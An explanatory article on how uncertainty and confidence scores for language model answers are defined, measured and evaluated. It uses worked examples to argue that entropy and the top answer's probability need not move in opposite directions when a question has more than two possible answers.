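# How uncertainty and confidence measures relate in language model outputs

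## What uncertainty and confidence scores measure

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its answers to factual questions are sometimes wrong, and the wrong answers tend to read as fluently as the right ones. Researchers therefore attach a number to an answer, or to the question, so that a user or a program can decide whether to accept the answer, discard it, look something up or pass the question to a person. Some of these numbers are called "uncertainty" and others "confidence", and papers commonly treat one as the reverse of the other. Whether that is right depends on what each number measures, which depends on how a model arrives at an answer.

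### From tokens to an output distribution

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes fresh probabilities for the next position. Since every step has a probability, a whole response has one too. If x is the question and the response y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L, then

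P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁).

This product is the sequence probability. The model's output distribution consists of the probabilities of all the responses it could give to the question.

Suppose someone asks a model what year the bridge in a small town opened, and only 1931 (answer A), 1934 (answer B) and 1887 (answer C) have non-negligible probability. The model writes a year as two tokens. For the first token, it gives "19" a probability of 0.9 and "18" a probability of 0.1. After "19", it gives "31" a probability of 7/9 and "34" a probability of 2/9. After "18", it gives "87" a probability of 1. Multiplying the two token probabilities for each year gives 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C.

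A real model's output distribution is too large to write out in full, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Researchers usually sample from it instead. They ask the model the same question many times, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and count the answers. Suppose ten samples of the bridge question give A seven times, B twice and C once. If the true probability of A is 0.7, the number of A's in ten samples has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so six or eight would not be unusual, and any score computed from ten samples is subject to the same noise.

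The decoder's settings also matter, most importantly the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1, the decoder uses the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares and rescales them, so the shares for the bridge question become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.01, although the model has learned nothing more about the bridge. At 0, the decoder always takes the most probable token, so all ten samples are the same and every score that compares samples becomes degenerate, as Lin, Trivedi and Sun pointed out in *Generating with Confidence* (2023). Users of commercial models cannot always change the temperature. According to an error message posted in a developer forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 mini accepts only the default of 1, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the parameter.

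### Scores for a question and scores for a response

Lin and colleagues write uncertainty as U(x), a property of the output distribution that depends only on the question x. They write confidence as C(x, y), which also depends on a particular response y. In their example, a model predicts a quantity as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² measures the uncertainty of the whole prediction, while −|y − μ|/σ measures confidence in a single value y and falls as y moves away from the mean.

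*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires a confidence score to lie between 0 and 1 and approximate the probability that the response is correct. It defines an uncertainty score as any function of the output distribution that does not single out one answer. An uncertainty score need not lie between 0 and 1, and it is not a probability of being correct. Usage in the field is looser, and *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as mostly interchangeable.

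The simplest confidence score is the sequence probability, which is 0.7 for answer A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. Each additional token multiplies it by a factor of at most 1, so a long response usually scores lower than a short one with the same meaning. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which for a response of L tokens equals P(y | x) raised to the power −1/L. Answer A has a perplexity of 1.20 and answer C has one of 3.16, while a response whose tokens all had probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity rises as the tokens become less probable, like an uncertainty score, even though it describes a single response.

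Entropy describes the spread of the whole distribution:

H = −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x), summed over all responses y.

Entropy is 0 bits when one response is certain and 1.58 bits when three are equally likely. For the bridge question, it is 1.16 bits. A researcher can estimate entropy from sampled responses by averaging −log₂ of their sequence probabilities. Here seven samples contribute 0.515 bits each, two contribute 2.322 each and one contributes 3.322, so the average is also 1.16 bits.

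Some papers use mean token entropy, a related measure that takes less compute. It averages the entropy of the next-token choice at each step of a single response. The two measures are easy to confuse but can behave quite differently. Mean token entropy is 0.62 bits along answer A but only 0.23 along answer C, even though C is the least probable of the three, because the remaining tokens are certain once the model has written "18".

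Semantic entropy is entropy over groups of responses that mean the same thing. A second model usually groups the responses. A sample reading "It opened in 1931" would join answer A's group. In the example, the three years have different meanings and each appears in only one wording, so semantic entropy is also 1.16 bits.

Measuring sample agreement does not require token probabilities. Lin and colleagues collect several responses, compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair, and then average. The similarity can be the share of words that two responses have in common, a crude measure that barely changes when one response adds a "not", or it can come from a small classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the bridge question, suppose the similarity is 1 for the same year and 0 for different years. The average similarity of one response to all ten samples,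 including itself, is then 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. These agreement shares serve as confidence scores. Averaging them over all ten responses gives 0.54, and subtracting that from 1 gives an uncertainty score of 0.46 for the question. A simpler uncertainty score is the number of distinct meanings, which is three here.

The two remaining scores come from asking the model about its answer. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the token "True" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true. Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes along with its answer or in reply to a follow-up question. The prompts in *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) show that the scores differ little in how they are obtained. For the same multiple-choice question, the first prompt permits only a letter, whose probability is the score. The second asks for a letter and a probability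 between 0.0 and 1.0, and the third presents a proposed answer and permits only "True" or "False". The ten samples determine neither P(True) nor verbalised confidence. A model could answer A seven times, B twice and C once, and then state that it is 95% sure of A, or 40% sure.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) divides such scores into question-level and answer-level scores. This division gives the following for the bridge question.

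| Score | Belongs to | Access it needs | Bridge question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | One response | Token probabilities | A 0.7, B 0.2, C 0.1 |
| Perplexity | One response | Token probabilities | A 1.20, B 2.24, C 3.16 |
| Entropy | The question | Samples and their token probabilities; counts alone can do for short answers | 1.16 bits |
| Semantic entropy | The question | As for entropy, plus a way to group responses by meaning | 1.16 bits |
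| Sample agreement, averaged over all responses | The question | Text of the samples | 0.54 (as uncertainty, 0.46) |
| Sample agreement with one response | One response | Text of the samples | A 0.7, B 0.2, C 0.1 |
| P(True) | One response | Probability of one token in a second query | Needs a further query |
| Verbalised confidence | One response | Text only | Needs a stated figure |

The access column matters in practice because some providers withhold the model's internal numbers, such as token probabilities. Researchers call methods that need these numbers white-box and methods that need only text black-box. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series, but reports that GPT-5.1 still returned some. For the same reason, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) could test GPT-5.4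 and GPT-5.6 only with black-box methods in *Why Don't You Know?*. Some measures can still be estimated from text alone, though with drawbacks. One can estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the answers, and compute a version of semantic entropy from the sizes of the groups.

### Where the spread comes from

None of these numbers shows why a model's answers vary. Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Shorinwa and colleagues give an example of each. No amount of training data would let a model predict tomorrow's temperature with certainty, so the spread in its answers is aleatoric. The seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 is 5, but GPT-4o mini gave it as 6. Better training could remove that error,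 so the uncertainty is epistemic.

The ten answers about the bridge have two possible explanations. The town may have appeared only once or twice in the model's training data, so the answers are partly guesses. Or the bridge may have opened to pedestrians in 1931 and to cars in 1934, so A and B are both defensible. The entropy is 1.16 bits in both cases. Lin and colleagues give a real example of the second kind of uncertainty. A model asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could properly answer 2017 or 2018, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018. Lin and colleagues measure the total of both kinds of uncertainty, as most of the literature does, because separating them is hard.

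The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, count ambiguous prompts as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve them. Goloburda and colleagues object that this uncertainty is reducible, since the user can resolve the ambiguity in one sentence. They prefer to distinguish gaps in knowledge, questions with several valid answers, and ambiguous questions. This division seems more useful for anyone building a system, because the system should search or abstain when it lacks knowledge, but ask the user to clarify when the question is ambiguous.

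### Testing a score against correct answers

To evaluate a score, researchers need to know which responses were right. They usually label a right response 1 and a wrong one 0, but labeling free-form text is itself a source of error. Early studies often measured word overlap with a reference answer and counted everything above a threshold as correct. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) object that the thresholds were arbitrary and that two answers differing only by a negation overlap almost completely. Researchers now commonly use a second language model to judge correctness. Lin and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-3.5, was accurate about 95% of the time. Goloburda and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with a human annotator's on 450 responses and found agreement between 98% and 100%,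 depending on the type of question.

With labels in hand, one can ask whether a confidence score means what it appears to mean. A score is calibrated if, among all the responses that receive the score t, a share t is correct. A calibrated model that is 70% confident is still wrong 30% of the time. The common measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the responses into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of responses in it:

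ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|.

Suppose 60 of 100 responses have a score of 0.9 and the other 40 have a score of 0.6. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 26 of the second (65%) are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The formula requires scores between 0 and 1, so an entropy of 1.16 bits cannot be compared directly with an accuracy. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore maps each uncertainty score onto that range before computing the error, and the result depends partly on the mapping.

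Ranking metrics avoid the problem because they use only the order of the scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if two correct responses have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct response has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. For an uncertainty score, AUROC is instead the probability that the incorrect response scores higher.

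A score can be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and every response receives a score of 0.7, the calibration error is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for choosing among answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case from a comparison of several scores on the same 99 trivia questions. For a DeepSeek model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.920 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.133. It averaged only 0.776, although 90.9% of the answers were right. Support from repeated samples had a lower ECE, 0.064, but also a much lower AUROC, 0.765. Only nine answers were wrong, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but each score did better on a different metric, which shows why a paper that reports only one kind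 can mislead.

The accuracy-rejection curve is closer to how people use these scores. It shows how accuracy on the remaining responses changes as one discards those with the lowest confidence (or the highest uncertainty). In an experiment by Lin and colleagues with LLaMA, a model from 2023, keeping only the half of the trivia questions whose sampled answers agreed most raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, but this also depends on the model's initial accuracy.

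The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) removes much of that dependence by measuring where the area falls between the areas obtained by discarding responses at random and by discarding them in the ideal order, worst first.

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for ideal − area for random)

A PRR of 1 means the scores rank responses as well as the ideal order, 0 means they do no better than chance, and a negative value means they do worse. In the AUROC example, discarding none, one, two and then three of the four responses, starting with the least confident, leaves accuracies of 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.667. The ideal order gives 0.5, 0.667, 1 and 1, which average 0.792, and random discarding averages 0.5. Using these averages as the areas, the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57. Accuracy falls at the second discard because the correct response with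 a score of 0.6 is removed before the incorrect one with 0.7. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve at 75% rejection because a system that refuses nearly every question is of little use.

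## The convention that higher uncertainty means lower confidence

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes confidence and uncertainty as two facets of one principle, that "higher confidence corresponds to lower uncertainty". The survey cites two papers for this but gives no argument. Neither paper states the convention or compares an uncertainty score with a confidence score, a comparison needed to test it.

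### What the cited papers contain

The older of the two, *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022), deals with classification. Xiao and colleagues trained five kinds of language model, all tiny by current standards, to choose between two labels for the sentiment of a review, three for the logical relation between two sentences, or four for the most sensible continuation of a sentence. The model gives each label a probability and predicts the most probable label, whose probability is the confidence. Xiao and colleagues use "uncertainty" in their name for techniques that adjust these probabilities, and "uncertain" to describe test cases whose top probability is low. Since each prediction has only one score, "uncertain" can hardly mean anything but "not confident".

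Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, do score free-text answers. Their method, BSDetector, gives an answer the confidence

C = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × S.

O is the average similarity between the answer and five further samples. S is the average score from asking the model twice whether the answer is correct, where "correct" scores 1, "not sure" 0.5 and "incorrect" 0. Suppose the proposed answer to the bridge question is 1931, and four of the five samples agree while one gives 1934. The model replies "correct" once and "not sure" once. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, then O is 0.8, S is 0.75 and C is 0.785. If the proposed answer were 1934, the same samples would give an O of 0.2.

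The score therefore applies to a response. Chen and Mueller call it an "uncertainty estimate", though they acknowledge that it is a confidence score in Lin and colleagues' terms. They also define AUROC as the probability that a correct answer has a higher "uncertainty score" than an incorrect one, so "uncertainty score" here means confidence. If it meant uncertainty, BSDetector's AUROC of 0.951 on grade-school mathematics problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo would imply that the model was usually more uncertain about its right answers than about its wrong ones.

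The two citations thus document how researchers customarily use the terms. This usage does little harm in classification, where a single probability often measures both uncertainty and confidence. Geng and colleagues extended it to free text, where researchers had begun to compute separate scores for the two. Their table of confidence estimation methods includes semantic entropy, which is an uncertainty measure.

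### Three strengths of "opposite"

The convention could mean any of three things, which differ in how much they claim.

The strongest form of the convention is an exact complement, C = 1 − U, so either number determines the other. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines confidence in a single statement within a response this way. It compares the statement with 20 further responses and assigns each an inconsistency of 0 if it supports the statement ("yes"), 1 if it contradicts it ("no") and 0.5 if it has no bearing on it ("not applicable"). Confidence is 1 minus the average. If 14 responses support the statement that a bridge opened in 1931, four contradict it and two have no bearing on it, the average inconsistency is 0.25 and the confidence is 0.75. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, also use a complement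 when they combine several scores for one piece of reasoning. Some of their scores rise with signs of an error, so they replace each such score p with 1 − p. The subtraction makes sense in both cases because the two numbers describe the same statement or response.

Order reversal is a weaker condition than complementarity, requiring only that confidence is lower whenever uncertainty is higher. Any strictly decreasing function between the two satisfies it. Taking −log₂ of the sequence probabilities for the bridge question turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.51, 2.32 and 3.32 bits. These values reverse the order of the probabilities without being their complements. AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio are therefore the same for both once the direction is set, but calibration error is not.

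The weakest reading of the convention is that, across many questions, confidence tends to be lower where uncertainty is higher. Individual questions can be exceptions, so someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer cannot be sure the pattern holds for it.

Geng and colleagues' wording allows no exceptions, so it describes order reversal. They also define two kinds of confidence score. A "relative" score has to rank predictions by their probability of being correct, and an uncertainty score that perfectly reversed this ranking would work equally well. An "absolute" score has to be calibrated, which order reversal does not ensure. For most of their survey, however, a tendency is enough. They can reasonably list entropy as a way to detect unreliable answers if wrong answers usually have higher entropy.

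### Competing definitions

Shorinwa and colleagues treat "uncertainty" and "confidence" as mostly interchangeable "for simplicity". They say that a large part of the field does the same and that another part distinguishes the terms more strictly, but they give no counts.

Lin and colleagues object that earlier work used the uncertainty of a question to predict whether one particular response was right. On their definitions, order reversal cannot hold among the responses to a single question. The bridge question, for example, has one entropy but three sequence probabilities. Reversal could hold at most between questions, and only if one response is chosen for each question.

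Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) adopt this distinction in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* and explicitly criticise the convention, citing Geng and colleagues and the two papers they relied on. They describe all three as suggesting that uncertainty "correlates" with lower confidence, but Geng and colleagues made a stronger claim and the other two papers do not go that far. Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that low uncertainty goes with high confidence because it requires one dominant answer, but that high confidence does not guarantee low uncertainty, because uncertainty also depends on the probabilities of all the other answers.

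They give no figures, but the following example illustrates the objection. Suppose one question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another has a top answer with a probability of 0.85 and fifteen others with 0.01 each. The second question has both the higher top probability and the higher entropy, 1.20 bits against 0.88. This cannot happen when both questions have only two possible answers, as the next section proves. The objection therefore shows that higher entropy does not always mean a lower top probability, but it does not rule out that tendency on average.

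Huang and colleagues do not keep to the distinction themselves. Their formula for "predictive entropy" is −log p(s | x), which depends on a single response s, so it measures lack of confidence in that response. They also repeat the normal-distribution example from Lin and colleagues but omit the absolute value, presumably by mistake. Without it, a value two standard deviations below the mean would have a confidence of 2, while the mean would have a confidence of 0.

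*Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines uncertainty differently, as the extent to which a model knows or does not know about an input. It defines confidence as the predicted probability that the model's answer is correct. Beigi and colleagues say that high confidence does not always mean low uncertainty. One of their examples is a network trained on cats and dogs that confidently classifies a picture of a bird as one or the other. Another is a language model that gives a confident answer when asked for the exact weight of a watermelon.

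These examples show that neither confidence scores nor uncertainty scores necessarily reflect what the model knows. They do not show that the two kinds of score disagree. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the high confidence score and the low uncertainty score agree, although both are misleading. This is a serious problem, but the convention that higher uncertainty means lower confidence could still hold, because it concerns how the scores relate to each other, not how they relate to the model's knowledge.

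Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, accept the distinction between uncertainty and confidence but treat the two as antonyms for practical purposes because, they say, nobody can enumerate every possible response. They want to know whether a model can answer a question before it generates anything, so that a system can search for information or call a larger model when necessary. They ask the model whether it can answer accurately and take the probability of "Yes", which they refine by averaging over the model's internal layers and the tokens of the prompt.

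This reason is not decisive by itself, because sampling can estimate entropy without a full enumeration. Their set-up gives a better one. They count a question as answerable if the model gets it right when it always picks the most probable token. Each question then has one relevant answer, and confidence in that answer depends only on the question, so calling a low confidence score "uncertainty" loses nothing here. AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio, which they report for every method, require only that uncertainty reverse the order of confidence. They leave the calibration error blank for entropy and perplexity.

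The same authors write the uncertainty of a generated answer as U(x, y), which depends on the response y. Other researchers also use scores that depend on the response, such as Huang and colleagues' −log p(s | x). Such a score is a confidence score with its direction reversed, so higher uncertainty means lower confidence by definition. Two papers can therefore use the same formulas but disagree about whether uncertainty and confidence are opposites, because only one of them lets U depend on the response.

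In addition to their formal definitions, Hu and colleagues (November 2026) distinguish the two measures by use. In their account, a system uses confidence to accept, rank or combine particular answers, and uncertainty to decide whether to abstain, consult a tool, ask for clarification or pass the question to a person. The distinction works well for choosing between answers such as 1931 and 1934, which requires a score for each answer, and for deciding whether to search before any answer exists, which requires a score for the question. But accepting and abstaining are two outcomes of one decision. A system can accept every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and abstain on the rest without a second score.

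### The case for the convention

Ordinary usage supports the convention when uncertainty and confidence concern the same claim. Someone who is uncertain whether the bridge opened in 1931 is not confident that it did. But a person can be uncertain which year the bridge opened and still be quite confident that it was not 1887. The output distribution for the bridge question follows the same pattern. Ordinary usage therefore does not support treating entropy and the probability of one answer as opposites, because entropy describes the whole distribution rather than a single answer.

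Researchers also use both uncertainty and confidence scores to predict errors. Even if uncertainty is usually high and confidence usually low when an answer is wrong, the two need not tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose that the model stated the confidence scores for the four responses in the previous section's AUROC example, and that each question also has an entropy estimated from samples.

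| Response | Correct | Confidence | Entropy of the question (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The confidence and entropy scores both predict errors with an AUROC of 0.75. But in four of the six possible pairs of responses, the one with higher confidence also has higher entropy. Only much more accurate scores would have to rank the responses similarly, and even two perfect predictors could order the correct answers differently, and the wrong answers too.

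Results from Chen and Mueller show that scores with this shared aim rank real answers differently. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on grade-school math problems, a basic measure of sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.660, while the model's judgment of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.831. On commonsense questions, agreement had the higher AUROC, at 0.583 compared with 0.506 for self-judgment. Two scores that ranked the answers identically would have had identical AUROCs, so reversing one of these scores and calling it "uncertainty" would not make it the opposite of the other.

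The most rigorous support comes from the theory of classification with a reject option. The oldest work that Lin and colleagues cite on the subject is a paper by Chow from 1970. Chow's rule is to reject a case when the probability of the best answer is too low, and it follows from comparing expected costs. Let a wrong answer cost e, let passing the question to a person cost r, and let a right answer cost nothing. If the best answer has probability p, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. The system should therefore answer when

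(1 − p) × e ≤ r, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − r/e.

If an error costs 10 and a referral costs 2, the threshold is 0.8. Answering 1931 to the bridge question would have an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the system should refer the question. The calculation assumes that p is the true probability of being right and that all errors cost the same.

In this rule, the risk of error is 1 − p, where p is the confidence in the best answer. Because 1 − p depends only on the output distribution, it also qualifies as an uncertainty score under Hu and colleagues' definition. They assign abstention to uncertainty, but here the system abstains based on a number they would call confidence.

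Chow's rule does not provide the same support for entropy. At the same costs, the rule has the system answer the question whose best answer has a probability of 0.85, where the expected cost of answering is 1.5, and refer the one whose best answer has a probability of 0.7, where that cost is 3. But the first question has the higher entropy, at 1.20 bits compared with 0.88, so any upper limit on entropy that let the system answer the first would also let it answer the second.

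## When entropy and the top answer's probability must move in opposite directions

How far entropy and the probability of the best answer can disagree depends on the number of possible answers. Here, confidence is p, the probability of the most likely answer, and uncertainty is the entropy of the same distribution. Because that distribution is known, any disagreement comes from the formulas and not from sampling noise or errors in a model's self-assessment.

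### Two possible answers

If a question has only two possible answers, the less likely one has probability 1 − p, and the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The slope of this function is log₂((1 − p)/p). Since p is the probability of the more likely answer, it lies between 0.5 and 1. When p is above 0.5, (1 − p)/p is less than 1, so the slope is negative and entropy falls as p rises. Each number therefore determines the other, and the convention always holds. For example, rejecting every answer with a probability below 0.8 is the same as rejecting every question with an entropy above 0.72 bits.

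With two possible answers, entropy always falls as the top answer's probability p rises, but it is not simply 1 − p. It falls by only 0.03 bits as p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, but by 0.47 bits as p goes from 0.9 to 1. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses this relationship to calculate the lowest error rate any predictor could reach from the entropy of human annotators' answers. The entropy determines that rate exactly for a yes-or-no label, but only bounds it when there are more than two labels.

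With only two possible answers, higher entropy always means a lower top probability on a single question, but this doesn't hold for averages across questions. Suppose a model is certain on half the questions in one test and evenly split on the other half. Its average entropy is 0.5 bits and its average top probability is 0.75. If its top probability is 0.87 on every question in another test, its average entropy there is 0.56 bits, so both averages are higher. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) gives the general limits. When the average entropy is H bits, the average of 1 − p, where p is the top probability, is at most H/2 and at least the value it would have if every question had entropy H. For 0.5 bits, these limits are 0.25 and 0.11. A model with lower mean entropy than another on true-or-false questions therefore doesn't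 necessarily have higher mean confidence, unless the difference in entropy is large.

### Three or more possible answers

Suppose ten samples for one question split 5–5 between two answers, while ten samples for another split 6–1–1–1–1 among five. Taking these shares as the probabilities gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The five-way split has higher confidence, measured by the top answer's probability (0.6 against 0.5), and also higher uncertainty, measured by entropy (1.77 bits against 1). Three answers are enough for both to be higher than in the 5–5 split, since (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.37 bits.

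Splitting the entropy into two parts shows what went wrong:

H = h(p) + (1 − p) × H(rest).

Here H(rest) is the entropy of the other answers after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The term h(p) measures the uncertainty about whether a sample will be the top answer, and (1 − p)H(rest) measures the remaining uncertainty about which other answer it might be. For the two-way split, h(0.5) is 1 bit and H(rest) is zero because only one other answer remains. For the five-way split, h(0.6) is slightly lower at 0.97 bits, but the four equally likely alternatives add 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits, an amount that the top answer's probability alone does not determine.

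Both numbers are correct for the example. Someone who gets one guess at what the model will say next has a better chance on the five-way split, where the most likely answer is right 60% of the time. Someone who guesses answers from most to least likely until one is right needs an average of 1.5 guesses on the two-way split and 2 on the five-way split.

For some pairs of distributions, every reasonable formula gives the same order. One distribution majorizes another if its largest probability is at least as large, the sum of its two largest is at least as large, and so on down the list. The majorizing distribution then has a top probability at least as high and an entropy no higher, so the two scores cannot conflict. Any two distributions over two answers are comparable in this way. The two-way and five-way splits are not comparable, because the five-way split has a higher largest probability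 (0.6 versus 0.5) but a lower sum of the two largest (0.7 versus 1). Volodina, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *Majorisation as a theory for uncertainty* that we cannot say which distribution in such a pair is more uncertain without specifying in what respect.

Other measures of concentration can also conflict with entropy. In *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, Syrjänen (2025) uses a version of the Gini coefficient, a statistic for income inequality, which weights every probability by its rank. On this scale, (0.68, 0.27, 0.05, 0) scores 0.753 and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) scores 0.667, so the first distribution is more concentrated. It also has higher entropy, at 1.105 bits compared with 1 bit.

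### The largest and smallest possible entropy

In *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, Feder and Merhav (1994) derived the exact range of entropy possible for a given p, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other answers. They use the error probability 1 − p, the chance that a guess at the most likely value is wrong. For a language model, this is the chance that a fresh sample differs from its top answer. It equals the chance that the top answer is false only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

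With M possible answers, the entropy cannot exceed

H_max = h(p) + (1 − p) log₂(M − 1).

This is Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano proposed in 1952. It follows from the two-part formula above, because M − 1 alternatives have their greatest entropy, log₂(M − 1), when they are equally likely. When the top answer has probability p, total entropy is therefore highest if each of the others has probability (1 − p)/(M − 1), as in the five-way split.

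The smallest possible entropy takes one more step. Moving probability from a less likely answer to a more likely one always lowers entropy, so the minimum comes from piling the remaining probability onto as few answers as possible. No answer can exceed p, however, or it would become the top answer. The best one can do is give probability p to as many answers as will fit and put whatever is left on one more. If n is the number that fit, which is 1/p rounded down to a whole number, the entropy is

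H_min = h(np) + np log₂ n.

When p is above 0.5, only one answer can have probability p, and the formula reduces to h(p), as in the two-answer case. When p is 0.4, the distribution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and its entropy is 1.52 bits. Sason and Verdú (2017) report in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* that Kovalevsky and then Tebbe and Dwyer found this bound in the 1960s, and that Feder and Merhav rediscovered it.

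Each bound is attained by an actual distribution, and blending the two distributions in different proportions gives every entropy in between without changing p. No formula that uses only p and M can therefore give a narrower range. The bridge question, with p = 0.7 and three possible answers, must have an entropy between 0.88 and 1.18 bits. Its actual entropy, 1.16 bits, is near the top of that range because the probabilities of the other two answers, 0.2 and 0.1, are fairly close.

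The bounds also give the range of top probabilities that a given entropy allows. With eight possible answers and an entropy of 1 bit, the lowest possible top probability is 0.50, which occurs when two answers are equally likely and the rest have probability zero. The highest is about 0.86, which occurs when the other seven answers have about 0.02 each. This value comes from solving h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 7 = 1, where p is the top probability. Similar calculations give the other rows for eight answers.

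| Entropy (bits) | Lowest possible top probability | Highest possible top probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The range of top probabilities possible at a given entropy shrinks to a single value at both ends of the entropy scale. Zero entropy means that one answer has all the probability, and the maximum of 3 bits means that all eight answers have 0.125 each. Near these extremes, the top probability can vary only a little at a given entropy. Entropy and top probability will therefore agree on a set of questions that are mostly either very easy or hopeless for the model, but they can disagree on a set of moderately hard ones.

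The scope for entropy and the top answer's probability to disagree grows quickly as that probability falls from 1. With eight possible answers, a question whose top answer has a probability of 0.9 has at most 0.75 bits of entropy, which is less than any question whose top answer has a probability of 0.78 or lower. If the top answer has a probability of 0.85, the entropy can reach 1.03 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of an even split between two answers.

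### Min-entropy and the Rényi family

A different uncertainty formula removes the disagreement altogether. Min-entropy is

H_∞ = −log₂ p,

where p is again the largest probability. It ignores all the other answers, so it falls whenever p rises, for any number of answers, and one can recover p from it as 2 to the power −H_∞. The two-way split has a min-entropy of 1 bit and the five-way split has one of 0.74 bits, so by this measure the question with the more probable top answer is also the less uncertain one.

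Min-entropy and ordinary entropy, which information theorists call Shannon entropy, belong to one family. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) × log₂ Σ pᵢ^α, summed over all the answers.

Raising each probability to the power α changes how much the small ones count. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy, and as α grows without limit, it approaches min-entropy. At α = 0, it gives the logarithm of the number of possible answers, however improbable some of them are. At α = 2, it gives "collision entropy", the negative logarithm of the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. Sason and Verdú show that, for a given distribution, the value never rises as α increases. The next table applies these measures to the two-way split, the five-way split, and a question whose top answer has a probability of 0.9 while a million others share the remaining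 0.1 equally.

| Order | Two-way split | Five-way split | 0.9 and a million others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 19.93 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 16.62 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.46 |
| 2 (collision) | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| ∞ (min-entropy) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

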